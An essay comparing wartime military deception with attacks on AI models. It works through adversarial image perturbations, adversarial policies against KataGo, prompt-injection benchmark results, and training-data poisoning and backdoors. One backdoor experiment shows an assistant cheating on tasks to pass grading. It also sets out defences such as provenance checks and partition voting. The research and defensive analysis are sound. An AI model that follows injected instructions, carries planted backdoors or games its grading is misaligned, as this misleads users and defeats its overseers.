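Numbering is especially revealing because an analyst can estimate the size of the whole set from a few examples. If the series starts at 1 and the analyst has seen k numbers, the highest of which is m, a standard estimate of the total is m + m/k − 1. Five sites with a highest number of 40 would suggest a total of about 47, and the estimate is just as good if all five are dummies.

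Decoys without numbers also carry information. A planner places them where they will protect something, and in proportions that suit a real force, so an analyst who recognises them can infer the plan. Each decoy that an enemy photographs, strikes and inspects also provides a labelled example of a fake, and a developer can use a few hundred of these to train a model to tell decoys from real equipment. Metinvest's replica guns are meant to be destroyed in large numbers, which gives Russia many chances to study them. The owner can change the design often, at some cost, but cannot easily tell when the old one has stopped fooling the enemy.

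## Feedback to the deceiver, and inputs built against a known model

Feedback is whatever a deceiver can learn about how the target is reacting. Often the only sign that a decoy still works is that the enemy keeps shooting at it. When a target does nothing about a planted report, the report may never have arrived, an analyst may have dismissed it, or a commander may have believed it but had no troops to move. A deceiver who can't tell which happened may spend months improving a story that never reached the target.

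The target's movements are poor feedback for a deceiver, since the same movement can have several causes. The Allies credited their radio deception with holding German troops in Norway, although the Germans weren't listening to it. A deceiver needs to see the target's own reports to learn which channels work and what the target believes.

### What ULTRA added

ULTRA was the Allied name for intelligence from deciphered enemy messages, especially those the Germans encrypted with Enigma machines. In *The Influence of ULTRA on World War II*, Deutsch names deception as the one activity for which ULTRA was always essential. He had served in the OSS, the American wartime intelligence service, and wrote in 1978, a few years after ULTRA became public.

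The codebreakers at Bletchley Park kept logs of what the Germans knew, or thought they knew, about where Allied units were, so a planner could find out whether an invented division had entered the German records. On the rare occasions when decrypted messages revealed a German suspicion, the Allies could plant evidence to address it. The people who ran these deceptions could not openly credit ULTRA, the intelligence from those messages, because in 1945 even classified reports such as Masterman's could not mention it.

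Deutsch probably goes too far in saying that running the double agents would have been inconceivable without ULTRA. The Germans who ran captured British radios in the Netherlands had no comparable source, but they could tell that London still trusted the radios because it kept sending agents and supplies. Such feedback can be enough when the deception is meant to make the target do something visible. Fortitude needed ULTRA more, because it was meant to keep German divisions where they were, and a division may stay put for many other reasons.

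ULTRA had gaps. A change of cipher could stop the Allies from reading a line of communication for months, and before the summer of 1943 they often solved the day's settings too late to act. The messages also recorded what German officers told each other, which wasn't always what they did. Rommel surprised the British in Libya by ignoring orders the British had read.

Silence was especially hard to interpret, because it could mean that the enemy believed the story or that they had stopped using the radio. Deutsch thinks it could reassure the planners, since a lack of German alarm suggested a deception was working. But Hitler banned radio traffic about the Ardennes offensive of December 1944, and the attack surprised the Allies.

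### How small changes add up

An attacker who has a copy of an AI model gets much better feedback than this. They can give the copy an input, read the output, change the input slightly and try again, limited only by computing power. Adversarial inputs are usually found this way.

Searching at random would be slow, so attackers use the gradient, as developers do in training. But an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and adjusts the picture, so the gradient measures how much the output would change if each part of the picture changed slightly.

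A very simple recognition program is enough to show why this works. Suppose it receives pictures of 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness x between 0 (black) and 1 (white). It multiplies each brightness by a weight w, which training has set to either +0.1 or −0.1, and adds up the results:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₀₀₀₀x₁₀₀₀₀

The program labels a picture "tank" if its score is positive and "truck" if it is negative. One picture of a tank scores 6.

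The gradient of this score is the list of weights. The attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.01 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, but 10,000 of them lower it by 10. The picture now scores −4, so the program labels it "truck". A person would hardly notice the difference, because no pixel has changed by more than 1 percent of the full range.

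Random noise of the same size would barely change the score. If a coin toss decided whether each pixel became lighter or darker, most of the changes would cancel out, and the score would typically move by about 0.001 × √10,000 = 0.1, a hundredth as much as with the deliberate change. A model can therefore work well with dirty lenses and bad light and still fail when an opponent chooses the errors.

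In more complex modern networks, the gradient changes as the picture changes, so the attacker takes many small steps and recalculates it after each one. In *Negative, suppression is VOID*, Strom (2021), a US Marine Corps officer, argues that soldiers can't frighten an autonomous weapon into taking cover, as they would a human enemy, and must learn to deceive it instead. Strom tried adversarial inputs and data poisoning on small classifiers with simulated data.

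### Full access, queries and transfer

An attacker with full access can read the model's parameters and calculate the gradient directly. Anyone who downloads a public model has this access.

Other attackers can only submit inputs and see the outputs. In the tank example, an attacker who sees the scores can work out every weight by changing one pixel at a time, which takes 10,001 queries, including one for the original picture. If the program returns only the label, each query reveals less and the attacker needs more of them.

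An attacker with no access to the target can build the input against a similar model and hope that it transfers. Suppose the target's weights have the same sign as the substitute's for 90 percent of the pixels. Then 9,000 of the changes lower the target's score and 1,000 raise it, so the score falls by 8. That is still enough to turn a picture that scored 6 on the target into a "truck". If the signs match for only 60 percent of the pixels, the score falls by 2 and the attack fails. In this example, the attack transfers only if the signs match for more than 80 percent of the pixels.

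Models trained on similar data often rely on similar patterns. But an attacker without access to the target model gets no warning that an input will fail, and so is in much the same position as a wartime planner without ULTRA.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

Go, a board game in which players surround territory and capture each other's stones, is a good test of whether very capable models have few weaknesses of this kind. The best Go programs are far stronger than people, and an attacker can only make legal moves.

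Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained an adversary by having it play repeatedly against a copy of KataGo. The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see the network's parameters.

Their first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that chose moves without looking ahead. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game. The researchers then gave KataGo a rule against such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games of the next test.

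They trained another adversary against the repaired program. This one lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the ring. KataGo's search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions it examines before each move. At 4,096 visits KataGo is much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary beat the original version in 97.3 percent of games. At ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

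The adversary loses to amateur Go players and beats KataGo only by steering the game into positions that KataGo misjudges. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and two copies of a strong player seldom create such positions, so its record against ordinary opponents is a poor guide to how well it plays in those positions.

Two human results give an idea of the size of the gap. In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, became the first person to win a series against KataGo, according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*. Shin had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds for each move, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). A Go expert on Wang and colleagues' team studied the adversary's games, copied its method by hand and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot after giving it a nine-stone head start. The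 eleven-stone difference between these results is very large, though the comparison is rough because the versions and time limits differed.

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers changed its training so that 0.08 percent of games started from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The old adversary soon stopped winning. It won again after Wang and colleagues trained it further against the repaired networks, using about half the compute the original attack had needed.

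Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). In one, an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then trained against it, for nine rounds. Another replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

| Defence | Earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (Wang and colleagues) | Won 0 of 50 games at 32 visits | Won 47% at 4,096 visits |
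| Nine rounds of attack and defence (Tseng and colleagues) | Won a few percent | Won 81% at 512 visits; another won 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer (Tseng and colleagues) | Won 2.5% at 512 visits | Won 78% at 65,536 visits |

KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions to its training, but a new adversary still beat the May 2024 network in 56 percent of games at 65,536 visits. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring. People found the variations about equally easy to defend against, but training KataGo on one variation protected it poorly against the next.

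The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 percent of its games after the nine rounds of training won only 4 percent when KataGo searched 4,096 visits instead of 512. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against a known attack took little computing. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training against them, so a faster way of finding them might make the defence much better. Up to May 2024, though, the researchers always found a new attack that worked, at least when KataGo's search was limited.

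### Instructions hidden in documents

Attackers can deceive a language model without calculating a gradient, because they can write to it in ordinary words. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a document, email or web page that the model will read. The model receives its user's request and the document as one sequence of text, and has no fully reliable way to tell which parts to obey. It therefore sometimes follows the attacker's instructions, whereas an intelligence analyst wouldn't carry out an order found in an intercepted letter.

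Gray Swan AI, several leading AI companies and two government institutes ran a public competition to measure this. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. In one scenario, a marketing email contained text meant to make an assistant mark an urgent message as read. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the model also hid what it had done from the user. Every model was vulnerable, and more capable models weren't reliably safer.

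The benchmark *On Task, Off Track* (October 2026) compared attacks with a fixed goal to attacks that pushed an agent towards a wrong answer close to its actual task. *BrowseSafe++*, a benchmark from the same month, tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks, first with existing injections and then with an attacker who could revise the text over up to 64 attempts per task.

| Test | Attack | Success rate, by model |
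|---|---|---|
| Dziemian and colleagues | People revising their attempts | 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Fixed goal, one attempt | 0% to 2.2% |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Wrong answer close to the task, one attempt | 3.4% to 16.4% |
| *On Task, Off Track* | Wrong answer close to the task, three attempts | 7.5% to 32.4% |
| *BrowseSafe++* | Existing injection, unrevised | 0.5% to 4% of tasks |
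| *BrowseSafe++* | Up to 64 attempts, with revision | 31% to 95% of tasks |

The competition's rates look low only because they count each attempt separately. An attacker with a 0.5 percent chance on each attempt would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 140 attempts. The competitors also kept succeeding at a fairly steady rate until the end, so they hadn't run out of ideas. But they could see the whole conversation before writing their text, which a real attacker usually can't.

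Some of the increase in *BrowseSafe++* could come from repetition alone. The unrevised injections worked against GPT-5.5 on 0.49 percent of tasks. An attacker who made 64 attempts with that chance each time would succeed on 27 percent of tasks (1 − 0.9951⁶⁴), or fewer if some tasks were harder than others. The measured figure was 65 percent, so revising the text must have helped. For Sonnet 5, repetition could in principle explain the whole rise from 2 to 31 percent.

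The agents were also easier to mislead than to control. Revised attacks got Sonnet 5 to give an answer the attacker had chosen in 41 percent of cases, but to change something in an application in only 8 percent. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 81 and 29 percent. A false answer can still do harm if an officer acts on it.

The higher success rates for wrong answers close to the task resemble Magruder's principle, since the planted text moves the agent only slightly from what it was already doing. These rates also mean that a model's resistance to absurd or obviously hostile instructions poorly predicts its resistance to plausible ones.

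Defences tested only against fixed attacks generally look stronger than they are. Dziemian and colleagues cite research from 2025 in which attackers who adapted their methods easily got past some defences that had no reported successful attacks. The repairs to KataGo also failed against attackers who adapted to them.

### No copy of the enemy commander

The Allies could read some of Hitler's messages, but they had no copy of him to test a story on. An officer could have played Hitler in a war game, but the British had trouble predicting Rommel even when they had read his orders. A commander who saw through a trick would also have remembered it. KataGo's parameters were fixed during each match, so the adversary could play it thousands of times without it adapting.

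Historical success rates therefore can't show how well a rehearsed attack would work, because no wartime deceiver had this much practice. History may even make defenders too confident, since many of the precautions that worked against human deceivers relied on the deceiver having to guess. A model's owner could reply that rehearsal requires access, which there are ways to take away.

Keeping the model secret does the most to restore the older situation. An attacker who has never run a missile's recognition program can only put out decoys, pay for each one and see whether a missile comes, as Ukrainian decoy makers do with Russian missiles now. But the enemy may recover the model from a drone that comes down intact, and an army that adapts a public model starts with one its enemies can download. The owner may also not know when secrecy has failed. Germany used Enigma until the end of the war,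 unaware that the Allies were reading its messages. And the Go expert didn't need access to the bot's network, because the expert had learned the trick from games against another copy of KataGo.

Query limits help against some attacks much more than others. At 100 queries a day, the attacker in the tank example would need more than three months to work out the weights, unless they used several accounts. The same limit would hardly slow the attacks in *BrowseSafe++*, which needed at most 64 attempts per task. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep changing the model while an attacker tries to learn how to exploit it, but left these for future work. On a battlefield, the cost of each decoy already limits the attacker, and the responses are harder to read than a score on a screen.

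The evidence on using a variety of models is mixed. The ring adversary had trained only against KataGo, and it won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. However, people who understood the method used it to beat both. In the injection competition, some general strategies worked on several families of models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios, but competitors could carry an idea from one model to the next, which may have inflated this result. The organisers also published 95 attacks on the Qwen model that failed against every closed model. They seem to have published these attacks because they didn't transfer, so the set can't be used to estimate how often attacks transfer.

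Frequent updates stop old attacks from working, as the first KataGo repair did, but they protect the owner only until the attacker breaks the new version. If the owner replaces a model every 30 days and the attacker takes 10 days to obtain and break each new version, the owner is exposed for the other 20. KataGo's training site lists 944 networks since November 2020, and anyone can download the latest one.

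A military that kept its model secret and replaced it often could force an attacker to start over each time with only what they could observe on the battlefield. The attacker would then be about as well placed as the Allies would have been without ULTRA. A company that sells a web-reading agent cannot do this, because an attacker can become a customer and start testing the new version on the day it comes out.

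## More sources, independent checks and traceable data

Keeping a model secret makes attacks harder to rehearse, but false evidence can still reach the model through its training data and sensors. The model's owner can also defend the evidence itself. Collecting more evidence, the most obvious defense, has a poor record.

### Collecting more

According to Heuer, American intelligence relied for years on better collection to counter deception. He thought this had helped it answer narrow factual questions but had done little to improve its judgements about an opponent's intentions or strategy.

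Heuer based this view partly on experiments with experts. The CIA's *Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), a chapter from one of his books, describes a study of eight experienced horse-race handicappers. From a list of 88 facts about each horse, they chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 they would most like to know. They then predicted the results of 40 past races four times, with more facts each time. On average, their accuracy did not change. Three got worse, two got better and three stayed the same, but all eight grew steadily more confident. In another study, 32 psychologists read a case file in four instalments, and their confidence rose strongly while their accuracy hardly changed.

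All the facts in the racing study were true, so it doesn't measure how experts cope with planted ones. Heuer also accepted that some new information helps a great deal. More detail about something an analyst has already considered usually adds little, but a correct value for a key fact can change the answer, and so can learning that a different fact matters more. In 1944, another agent's report about the invented army in Kent would only have made the Germans more certain that it existed, but a reliable inspection of its camps could have exposed the deception.

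An AI developer can try the same remedy by adding training data to dilute any poison. This works against poison that makes a model generally worse, because the damage shrinks as the poisoned share of the data falls. Halder and colleagues found that it shrank faster in larger models, though those models also started with more damage. Dilution helps much less against backdoors, because Souly and colleagues needed nearly the same number of planted documents regardless of the amount of clean text.

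Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. They told a model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. When they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

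Longer training does not explain the change. A copy trained on only the poisoned lists for the same number of steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists without clean ones produced at most 4 percent German.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help a model to separate two possible causes. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so training can attach the German habit to either. An invented example shows how this might work. Suppose the number task adds 3a to the strength of the habit and the name adds b, where the 3 reflects how much more of the prompt the task takes up. Training looks for values that fit the examples while keeping a² + b² small. The poisoned examples require

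3a + b = 1

and the smallest solution is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If someone called Michael then asks for a short story, the number task is absent and the habit has a strength of only 0.1. The clean lists add the requirement that 3a = 0. The solution is now a = 0 and b = 1, so the name alone produces the full habit.

The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones in task and format. Unrelated instruction data did not produce the effect and tended to weaken the habit. The effect also extended beyond harmless quirks. In one experiment, the poisoned examples showed an assistant cheating on its tasks under an instruction that only passing the grading mattered. Adding honest examples raised the rate of harmful answers to other questions from 6.7 to 15.7 percent when that instruction was present, but did not change the rate under a normal instruction.

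These experiments involved fine-tuning small models, so they don't show what happens when a developer trains a large model from scratch. One of the models could also learn the German habit from poisoned lists alone if it saw enough of them. Still, the results mean that a developer who suspects a batch of data shouldn't assume that more data of the same kind will make it safe.

Trusted examples can be more useful at a later stage. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that putting clean worked examples in the prompt protected models against some attacks on fine-tuning. Further training on trusted data worked well in some studies but not others, and some attackers design their poison to survive it.

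### Different kinds of sensor

R. V. Jones compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world through sight, sound, smell and touch. In *Some Lessons in Intelligence*, a talk he gave at CIA headquarters in 1993, he recommended having as many channels as possible and making each one more sophisticated, so that an opponent's false signals would not match real ones. Improving a channel can cost less than adding another. The metal strips that British bombers dropped over Hamburg reflected radio waves much as a bomber does, but they drifted on the wind. A radar that also measured speed could have told the two apart without another sensor.

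Jones treated expert opinion as one more source that could be wrong. British chemical-warfare experts dismissed reports of German nerve gas, probably because the substances were new to them. Other experts thought the V-2 rocket's warhead weighed 5 to 10 tons, but Jones concluded from decrypted German messages that it weighed no more than one ton. Neither mistake involved deception. A recognition program's label should likewise count as one report among several, however good the program's record is.

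A target with several sensors still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Requiring several signals made naval mines harder to set off by imitating a ship, but easier for a real ship to evade. Minesweepers could set off a magnetic mine by towing a cable that carried pulses of current. During the Second World War, Germany therefore built mines that needed two signals at once, such as a ship's magnetic field and the noise of its engines. In 1944 it also used the drop in water pressure beneath a moving ship, which sweepers had no practical way to imitate. But a ship that moved slowly enough hardly changed the pressure, so it could pass over such a mine safely.

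Burglar alarms involve the same choice. The US military's building criteria, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), discuss detectors that combine a microwave sensor with an infrared one. These give fewer false alarms if both sensors must detect an intruder before the alarm sounds. But in vaults and secure rooms, the criteria permit them only if either sensor can set off the alarm by itself, so that an intruder who evades one sensor must still evade the other.

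Suppose each sensor detects 95 percent of real targets and reports a target that isn't there 2 percent of the time, and that the sensors' errors are independent:

| Rule | Real targets detected | False alarms | To plant a decoy, fool | To hide a real target, fool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two must agree | 90% | 0.04% | Both | Either one |
| Either of two is enough | 99.8% | 4% | Either one | Both |
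| Two of three must agree | 99.3% | 0.12% | Two | Two |

An army with two sensors should require both to agree if it worries mainly about wasting missiles on dummies, and act on a report from either if it worries more about missing a hidden launcher. Opponents usually combine decoys with camouflage, so they can exploit either rule. A third sensor removes this weakness but adds cost, weight and power consumption, and a cheap drone may have little margin for any of them.

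In many AI systems, a single network takes in all the measurements and learns during training how to combine them, rather than following a fixed rule of this kind. If the camera was the most informative sensor in the training data, the network may rely on it so heavily that an attacker needs to fool only the camera. Security researchers have degraded systems that combine a camera with lidar by attacking the camera alone. They have also 3D-printed objects whose shape hides them from both sensors. Combining sensors therefore gives less protection than the table suggests. DARPA's planned exercises with ground vehicles that carry both sensors should give a better idea of how much protection remains outdoors.

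A system can at least record when its sensors disagree. A vehicle that looks like a launcher on camera but gives off no heat might be a decoy, or a real launcher that has been parked all night. A person can't investigate the disagreement if the network has merged the two measurements into a single score.

### Comparing with old records

A deceiver can add a heater to a dummy tank to fool a thermal sensor, but can't alter photographs already in the target's archive. Archived photographs helped the US Air Force's Special Studies Group expose Soviet command bunkers disguised as research sites. According to Bruce, the group looked for anomalies and compared changes across ten years of imagery. A disguise that works in one photograph may fail over a long series, because its owner has to imitate the traffic, deliveries and building work of a real research site for years.

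Suppose 5 percent of the photographs of a disguised bunker show something odd, such as an unexplained convoy, compared with 1 percent of those of a real research site. A single odd photograph is then five times as likely if the site is a bunker, which isn't much to go on. Five odd photographs out of 100 are about 60 times as likely, since

(0.05/0.01)⁵ × (0.95/0.99)⁹⁵ ≈ 62

The calculation assumes that the oddities are independent, however, and five pictures of the same convoy would count as only one.

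The method is slow. The Soviet Union began building deep bunkers in the late 1940s, decades before the Air Force worked out what these two were for. The method also requires someone to keep old images that seem to show nothing of interest and to pay specialists to re-examine them. A commander with ten minutes to decide whether a launcher is real can use the method only if earlier pictures of the same spot are already available.

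Developers can keep dated copies of their training data for the same purpose. They can detect a source's sudden growth, like that of the Pravda site in the archive DFRLab searched, only by comparing copies from different dates. Such growth is a better reason for suspicion than anything a filter might detect in the wording of a single page. Developers could also train small models on the older and newer copies and examine the subjects on which their answers differ.

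Most of those differences will be innocent, because honest people write about changes in the world. A developer who trained only on the older copy would avoid the newer poison, but the model would lack information about recent events. A milder precaution is to wait a few weeks before using new pages, which would give the editors of an online encyclopedia, for example, time to remove vandalism. Waiting would not help against a website that published false stories and left them up, and an archive gives no protection against material that an adversary planted before the archive began.

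### Tracing where data came from

Some large collections of pictures consist of web addresses and captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. If a website's registration lapses, an attacker can buy its address and put a different picture there. The developer can detect the swap with a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Changing even one pixel changes the code, and it is practically impossible to make a different file with the same code. A digital signature also shows who vouched for the file. In May 2025 guidance on AI data, the US National Security Agency and its partners recommended using both measures and keeping records of where data came from.

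These checks take few resources and work well against someone who alters data in storage or on the way to the developer, but they can't show that the data were true. The Germans knew who Curveball was, and a signature on each of his reports would have proved only that he was the source. A pilot over Kosovo who mistook a log for a gun could have signed the strike report in good faith. Hashes are also hard to use on web pages, which change all the time for ordinary reasons.

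A target therefore has to vet its sources as well as record them. Jones describes a successful check of this kind. In December 1943 the American chiefs of staff suspected that the evidence for Germany's V-1 flying bomb might be a German deception, meant to distract the British from preparing the Normandy landings. They agreed to send equipment to defend against the weapon if somebody they chose could examine all the evidence. Jones resented being doubted, but had orders to share what he had. The Americans sent H. P. Robertson, a Princeton mathematician, who was convinced within an hour that the evidence was genuine.

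Robertson could look at the original evidence, whereas the Americans who relied on Curveball couldn't question him. An organisation that buys labelled images for a military model needs access like Robertson's so it can inspect the images, find out who labelled them and have some relabelled by people who haven't seen the first labels. This takes far more work than checking a signature, so a buyer can do it thoroughly only for a sample or for the most important sources.

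Developers rely mostly on automatic filters for web text. These filters can remove a lot of planted material even when they weren't designed to, as in the simulations by Graf and colleagues. But a filter can remove only what it can distinguish from good data, and some poisoned data looks harmless when each example is examined on its own.

*Phantom Transfer* (2026) tested defences against this sort of poisoning. The researchers had models write training data that would make other models favour a chosen person or thing, and tried four such targets. The defences included filters that examined many examples together. In one version of the test, the defender knew only that the data might be poisoned, while in another the defender knew exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted. The study found that the poisoning could survive defences of this kind.

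A cautious developer who tests a new batch of data by training a small model on that batch alone can also miss poisoning, as the German experiment shows. Clarke and colleagues varied the proportion of poisoned lists in a collection of 30,000. When all the lists were poisoned, the model never answered in German, so the developer's test would have found nothing. When 30 percent were poisoned, it answered in German 58.7 percent of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael. The developer needs to test the batch in the mixture that the final model will use, and would still have to think of trying the name Michael.

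### Separate models that vote

Even if nobody can reliably find planted documents, a developer can limit how much of a system each one affects. Resistance networks similarly organised themselves into small cells so that a captured member could betray only a few others. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) apply this idea to training data by dividing it into separate parts, training a model on each and having the models vote on every answer. They assign each example to a part by applying a fixed formula to it, so adding a new example doesn't move any of the others.

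Suppose 1,000 models vote on whether a picture shows a tank or a truck, with 600 for "tank", 350 for "truck" and the other 50 for something else. Each planted document reaches one model. At worst it moves that model's vote from "tank" to "truck", which narrows the gap of 250 by two. After 124 planted documents, "tank" still wins by 476 votes to 474. The 125th produces a tie at 475, and the result then depends on how the system breaks ties. In general, k planted documents can't change the answer if

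votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

This holds whatever the documents contain, and nobody has to detect them. The guarantee covers fewer documents if an attacker edits existing ones, because the formula may send the edited version to a different part. That changes the data for two models, so each edit counts as two changes.

Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor with 250 documents, twice as many as this vote is guaranteed to withstand. In the worst case, that many would reverse the result, to 350 for "tank" and 600 for "truck". But that assumes one document can completely control a model. In their experiments, 100 documents weren't enough to plant a backdoor in a single model, so one or two probably wouldn't change a model's vote.

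The method can guarantee more protection on easier tasks. Levine and Feizi could guarantee at least half of the answers on a test of handwritten digits against more than 500 planted images, but on small colour photographs of animals and vehicles they could do so against only nine. A model can learn digits from few examples, so the developer can divide the data into many parts and still train an accurate model on each. The *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, no defence can tolerate more than about N/n poisoned examples in a collection of N. If the conjecture is right, voting is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

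Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, extended the method to language models. In one test, they divided 50,000 examples among 500 copies of a small model and fine-tuned each copy on its own 100 to choose the right software tool for a request. Together the copies chose correctly 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model without fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5 percent of the data, to change the system's choice.

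The protection requires a lot of computing. Running the 500 copies one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds for each answer, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model. Running them all at once would take 0.3 seconds but require about 500 times the hardware. When Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned only the last three layers of each copy, so that the copies could share the rest of the computation, the system was about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54 percent and the median number of examples an attacker would need fell to 163.

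Longer answers are harder to protect because changing one word affects everything that follows. The copies have to vote on each token before any can continue. With 20 copies, the basic method could guarantee that about the first six tokens would stay the same despite one poisoned example. With nine poisoned examples, it could guarantee less than one token on average.

It is easier to guarantee that an attacker can't make a model produce one particular harmful sentence, such as advice to mix bleach with ammonia, because the guarantee can ignore harmless changes of wording. Against nine poisoned examples, Ghitu and Wicker could rule out a harmful continuation for an average of eight or nine tokens, and for more than 20 if the attacker had to succeed on many prompts at once. But the defender has to specify the harmful sentence in advance, and an intelligence summary could mislead its reader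 in many ways that nobody had listed.

Voting also helped in a test far outside what these guarantees cover. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10 percent of a dataset of human preferences to make models promote or disparage targets such as Tesla and Starbucks. The attack succeeded in up to 48.9 percent of cases against a single model, but in no more than 5.73 percent against 20 copies that voted. They had not designed the poison to defeat a vote, so this result is weaker than a guarantee.

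The method is least practical in pretraining, when a model takes in most of its web text. If a developer divided the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model among 1,000 models, each share would be enough for a model with only 13 million parameters, a thousandth of the original's size. Even with their votes combined, models that small would be a poor substitute for the large one.

Ghitu and Wicker avoided this problem by starting every copy from the same trained model and dividing only the fine-tuning data among them. Their guarantees therefore don't cover anything planted during the original training. If that model already has a backdoor, all 500 copies may inherit it, and they could all vote for the attacker's answer.

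The same vote can give more protection if the developer knows where the data came from. If the developer divided the data by website instead of by document, everything from one site would go to the same model, so an attacker who filled the site with a million pages would still control only one vote. In the example with 1,000 models, the answer would be safe against an attacker with 124 websites. The Pravda network has about 150, so the developer would also need to discover that those sites belong to one network and assign them all to one model.

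## Suspicion, competing explanations and specialist staff

A developer will discover that 150 websites belong to one network only if somebody suspects it and looks. But a target that expects deception may also reject the truth. Heuer relates that Whaley found ten cases in which one side obtained the other's detailed plans before an attack. The targets believed all five of the plans that were fabricated and rejected four of the five that were genuine.

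Targets judged captured plans correctly in only one of the ten cases. Someone tossing a coin would do that badly only about 1 percent of the time. A likely reason is that deceivers make false plans fit what the target expects. A real plan doesn't have to convince the enemy, and the attacker may have chosen it because the enemy thinks it unlikely. If so, judging captured plans by their plausibility would usually give the wrong answer. But ten cases are very few, and the collection probably misses some in which the target believed a real plan and the attacker called off the attack.

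Fear of deception can also lead analysts to mistake a sincere peace offer for a trick. In November 1977 Israeli military intelligence judged that President Sadat's announced visit to Jerusalem was most likely a cover for an Egyptian attack. Sadat made the visit, and Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty sixteen months later.

### Two sets of captured papers

Heuer doesn't name Whaley's ten cases, but two well-known incidents show how hard such papers are to judge. On 10 January 1940 a German light aircraft lost its way and came down in Belgium, near the river Maas. Its passenger, Major Helmuth Reinberger, was carrying plans for an attack through Belgium and the Netherlands. He tried to burn them, but the Belgians saved enough to read.

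The Belgians then tested whether the papers were genuine by letting Reinberger meet German attachés in a room with hidden microphones. They heard him assure the attachés that he had destroyed the plans. This helped convince the Belgians, but the Dutch commander-in-chief didn't believe the warning, and some Allied officials suspected a trick. Hitler postponed the attack, and when it came in May, the main thrust was through the Ardennes. Anyone who still relied on the papers by then would have been badly misled, even though they were genuine.

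In Egypt in August 1942, the British army used maps that showed where vehicles could drive easily. Before the battle of Alam el Halfa, General Montgomery's staff had a false one printed that marked an area of soft sand as firm, and left it in a wrecked scout car for the Germans to find. The Germans took it. When Rommel attacked at the end of the month, his tanks struggled through soft sand and used up fuel they could not spare.

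A captured German general reportedly confirmed that the map had influenced the route. It is hard to say how much the map mattered, because minefields, air attacks and the loss of fuel ships also hampered Rommel. The Germans could not easily have checked it, since the ground lay behind British minefields. The Belgians could test their find without relying on whether the plan seemed likely, which was more useful than general wariness.

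### The Nosenko affair

Heuer's *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment* (1987) describes the case of Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the Soviet security service, the KGB, who offered information to the CIA in 1962 and defected to the United States in 1964. Nosenko said he had handled the KGB's file on Lee Harvey Oswald, who had shot President Kennedy two months earlier, and that the KGB had played no part in the killing. CIA officers had already decided after the 1962 meetings that Nosenko was under KGB control. In April 1964 the agency confined him and began a hostile interrogation. The interrogators aimed to prove his guilt and generally ignored the information he gave.

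In February 1967 the division responsible for Soviet operations submitted an 835-page case against Nosenko, describing hundreds of gaps and discrepancies in his story. Three experienced officers later reviewed it and agreed that most of these were insignificant. They concentrated on 14 that at least one of them thought important, and found innocent explanations fairly easily. Two of the three concluded that Nosenko was genuine, and the third became much less sure that he wasn't. The length of the list was weak evidence, because years of hostile questioning would produce inconsistencies in almost anybody's story.

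Meanwhile, suspicion had spread to other sources. Some officers, including James Angleton, the head of counterintelligence, believed in a Soviet "master plot" in which the KGB had penetrated the CIA and was sending it false defectors. Anyone who supported Nosenko's story became a suspect too. Nosenko had suggested recruiting two Soviet diplomats he knew. The CIA had independent evidence that both men might be open to an approach, but the division took this evidence as a sign that the KGB was offering them. John Hart, who came out of retirement in 1976 to investigate, wrote in an internal CIA study that the master plot theory had "shattered the whole basis for confirmation".

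The reasoning also broke a basic rule of probability. Before anyone checks a source's story, the probability that he is a plant must equal

P(confirmed) × P(plant, if confirmed) + P(not confirmed) × P(plant, if not confirmed)

This is an average, so if confirmation makes it more likely that he is a plant, a lack of confirmation must make it less likely. Nosenko's accusers counted both against him, so neither could have cleared him.

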